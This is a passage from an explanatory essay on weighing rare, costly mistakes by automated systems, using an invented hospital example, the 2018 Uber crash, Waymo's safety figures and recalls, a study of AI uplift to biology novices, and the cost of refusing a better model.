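| Turning on missing information | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,390 | | 400,990 |

The software is right for 98.6% of patients, but the rare cases account for more than 99% of the expected loss (how bad each kind of mistake is, multiplied by how often it happens).

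A buyer who compares accuracy may therefore choose the wrong improvement. Halving the ordinary mistakes would raise accuracy from 98.6% to 99.1% and cut the loss by about 0.1%. Getting 70% of the rare cases right instead of 60% would raise accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point but cut the loss by a quarter. The hospitals also can't draw up this table from their own charts, because the charts don't show which patients belong in the second row.

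### When to ask a person

The same costs determine when it is worth asking a doctor or nurse to look at a patient. Let *p* be the chance that the software's answer is a serious mistake, *L* the cost of that mistake and *c* the cost of asking. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. If the person always gets it right, asking costs only *c*. The hospital should therefore ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*, which means *p* > *c* ÷ *L*

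If asking a person costs 20 and a serious mistake costs 1,000, the hospital should ask whenever the chance of a serious mistake is above 2%. If the person would catch only half of the mistakes, which is quite plausible given the evidence on oversight, the threshold doubles to 4%.

For a patient picked at random, the chance of a serious mistake is 1% × 40% = 0.4%. Asking about every patient would cost 2,000,000, five times the 400,000 loss it would prevent, so asking is worth the money only when the chance of a serious mistake is above 2%. The hospital therefore needs a sign that identifies a group in which more than 5% of patients are of the rare kind, since 5% × 40% = 2%.

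The sign does not have to be very reliable to be useful. Suppose the nurses feel uneasy about 5,000 patients, including 800 of the 1,000 rare cases. Asking a doctor about all 5,000 costs 100,000 and prevents 320 serious mistakes, which would have cost 320,000. Acting on the nurses' unease therefore saves 220,000, even though 84% of these patients are ordinary cases.

The software estimated the risk for the man with the hip operation at 2%, exactly on the threshold. His own risk was probably much higher, and the rule works only if somebody knows that.

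### How many trials it takes

Small chances are hard to measure even when the cases are all alike. If each trial has a chance *p* of a serious failure, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a system with a failure rate of *p* would get through it no more than 5% of the time:

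(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

To support the claim that software fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 474,000. A hospital that tried the software on 20 patients a day would need about 41 years to complete even the 300,000 trials.

These trials must come from the conditions in which people will use the system. If the testers collected 300,000 ordinary cases, they would learn nothing about the rare ones. Strictly speaking, the count also applies to only one version of the software, because an update may introduce a failure that earlier trials could not have revealed.

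In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to drive autonomous cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives one of their results: showing with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death.

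In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, a safety researcher objects that this calculation considers only the miles driven. Developers take precautions when they build such a car, so they have some grounds for confidence before its first trip. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a car has a flaw that would cause a crash on average once in 10,000 trips. After 10,000 trips without a crash, she should still put the chance of the flaw at 27%. If careful design work had already lowered her estimate to 10%, the same trips would lower it to 4%.

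The objection is correct, but it means that much of the justification must come from the earlier evidence. Engineers design and simulate for the situations they have thought of, so their confidence may be least justified in unusual situations.

### Few past cases, no second try and the same error everywhere

People work hard to prevent disasters, so records contain few to learn from. A training set of 10,000 of the invented patients would include only about 100 of the rare kind, and their charts would all leave out what mattered. Human experts have a similar difficulty. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a nurse's intuition about something she meets once in a career deserves little trust, because she has had no practice or feedback.

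A mistake may also be impossible to correct, as when a hospital sends a patient home with poor advice and he dies.

Using one model in many places adds the risk that it will make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose a new infection changes patients' behaviour before it affects their charts, and 100 hospitals each admit one such patient on the same weekend. If 100 doctors decide independently and each is wrong 40% of the time, about 40 patients go untreated, but the doctors who treat the other 60 alert everybody to the infection. If the hospitals all follow the same software and the charts look alike, the software will probably be right about all 100 patients or wrong about all of them. The average number of mistakes over many such weekends may be the same, but when the software is wrong, no hospital discovers the problem in time to warn the others.

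Copies of a model make the same mistakes, which statisticians call correlated errors, so a second copy is useless as a check on the first. But a company that finds the fault can correct every copy within days, which is much faster than retraining thousands of doctors.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and described what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

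The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 110 metres in that time. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Fortune (2019), it first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. Fortune quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

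By the time the software calculated that a crash was imminent, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in. She had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. It also described long spells of inattention as a typical effect of working with automation.

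Any driver could have told the engineers the missing fact, that people cross roads where there is no crossing. The crash is therefore good evidence that leaving out an ordinary fact can have very serious consequences, but it does little to support the claim that some knowledge can't be written down.

### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Driverless cars have since become much safer. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

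An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general picture. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found 68% fewer of these crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

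Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, who may be distracted or in an old car, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for recent human-driven cars. This answers the objection about old cars, but people driving recent cars may still be distracted.

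These figures are weak evidence about deaths alone. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's total distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo says it has too few miles to assess deaths separately. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, where it had driven much less.

### Failures in unusual situations

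The software did worse in situations that drivers rarely meet. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why. The company had designed the cars both to wait for school buses and to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August, an update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

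Each aim makes sense by itself, and engineers wrote it down easily. The software chose wrongly between the aims, as the bad chess player did between Ryle's maxims. All 3,067 driverless cars had received the update. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and corrected the fault across the fleet in November. But the regulator opened a new inquiry a year later, and most of the violations had happened after the correction, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

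NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, an empty driverless car detected flood water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it. Unlike the ward software, the car had the crucial information, but it still made the wrong decision.

Roadworks caused more lasting trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six Waymo cars that drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. Waymo took its cars off the freeways, improved the software and returned them in June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent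 hazard to public safety", and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. The new recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and the company has not yet found a lasting remedy.

One car also tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused when he first saw this manoeuvre as a driver new to California. But he slowed down and stayed behind, because police who drive like that probably don't want to be overtaken. Knowing to do this is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, although Hogan could easily put it into words afterwards.

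Errors in a fleet can be correlated. In the roadworks case, seven cars made much the same mistake on one day. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Many cars stopping at once is more serious than one car stopping, because together they can block a city's streets when emergency crews most need them.

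Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the harm so far is very small compared with the 841 injury crashes the company calculates it has avoided. But Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, Infobae reports. Waymo's figures cover city streets, so they cannot show whether a car is safe among workers on a closed freeway.

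### Relying on a gap as a safeguard

Some people count on novices' lack of tacit knowledge to protect the public from the misuse of biology. Language models can answer difficult questions about biology, but a novice who wanted to misuse the answers might lack the manual skill that people acquire in a laboratory, which is an example of somatic tacit knowledge. If lacking that skill doesn't prevent misuse, the harm could be enormous.

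AI's results on tests of knowledge alone are not very reassuring. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, notes that a model from early 2025 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

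The research group Active Site tested whether such help carries over to physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks, one group could use only the internet, while the other also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

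One reassuring interpretation is that the models' knowledge did not make up for the novices' lack of skill. Informed forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to succeed, so both groups found the work much harder than predicted. The researchers had also made the work easier than it would be in reality by providing the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks.

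Others find the same results less comforting. The AI group tended to get further through the tasks even when they did not finish. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore describes a positive trend but no significant advantage. The researchers had also expected one task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it.

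The trial was also too small to be conclusive. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Even if all 77 people with AI had failed, the formula for trials without failure would have allowed a true success rate of nearly 4%, which would matter if many people tried.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them are both improving. They also suggest that trained people may benefit more than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer. The trial is good evidence that, in the summer of 2025, using models that scored highly on a biology test did not make novices competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence that this will remain true. The upper end of the range matters more here than the best estimate because the loss from being wrong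 is so large.

### The cost of refusing a better model

Refusing to use a model out of caution can also harm people. If the model makes fewer mistakes than people on average, as formulas did in most of Meehl's comparisons, refusing it means accepting the additional mistakes that people make. The victims of those mistakes are hard to identify, because recall reports don't list the crashes that a driverless car would have prevented.

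GHSA, which represents American state road safety officials, makes this argument in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting how many people human drivers kill. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants the cars judged on data from millions of miles rather than one viral video. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

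The example of the invented hospitals shows when the argument succeeds. Suppose that people working without the software are right in 97% of ordinary cases and 90% of rare ones.

| Who decides | Ordinary mistakes | Serious mistakes | Total cost if a serious mistake costs 5 | Total cost if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 990 | 400 | 2,990 | 400,990 |
| People | 2,970 | 100 | 3,470 | 102,970 |

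The software makes 1,980 fewer ordinary mistakes but 300 additional serious ones. It is the better choice as long as a serious mistake is less than 6.6 times as bad as an ordinary one (1,980 ÷ 300). If a serious mistake is 1,000 times as bad, it is right to reject the software, even though it is more accurate overall.

On city streets, the argument for driverless cars is strong because common crashes also injure and kill people. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, so each million miles driven by people instead adds about three injury crashes. Unusual failures would have to be far more harmful than they have been so far to cancel that advantage. Nobody has published a comparison that supports the same conclusion for freeways. Keeping the cars off freeways preserves most of the known benefit while Waymo works on the closed-lane problem.

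The answer also depends on what people would do without the model. At three in the morning, a nurse with thirty sleeping patients has little chance to notice that one of them has stopped joking. If she, like the model, would be right in only 60% of the rare cases, the model makes serious mistakes no more often than she does and makes fewer ordinary ones, so it is the better choice however harmful a serious mistake is. The hospital could then rely on the model overnight and ask for the nurse's opinion in the morning, after she has seen the patients awake.
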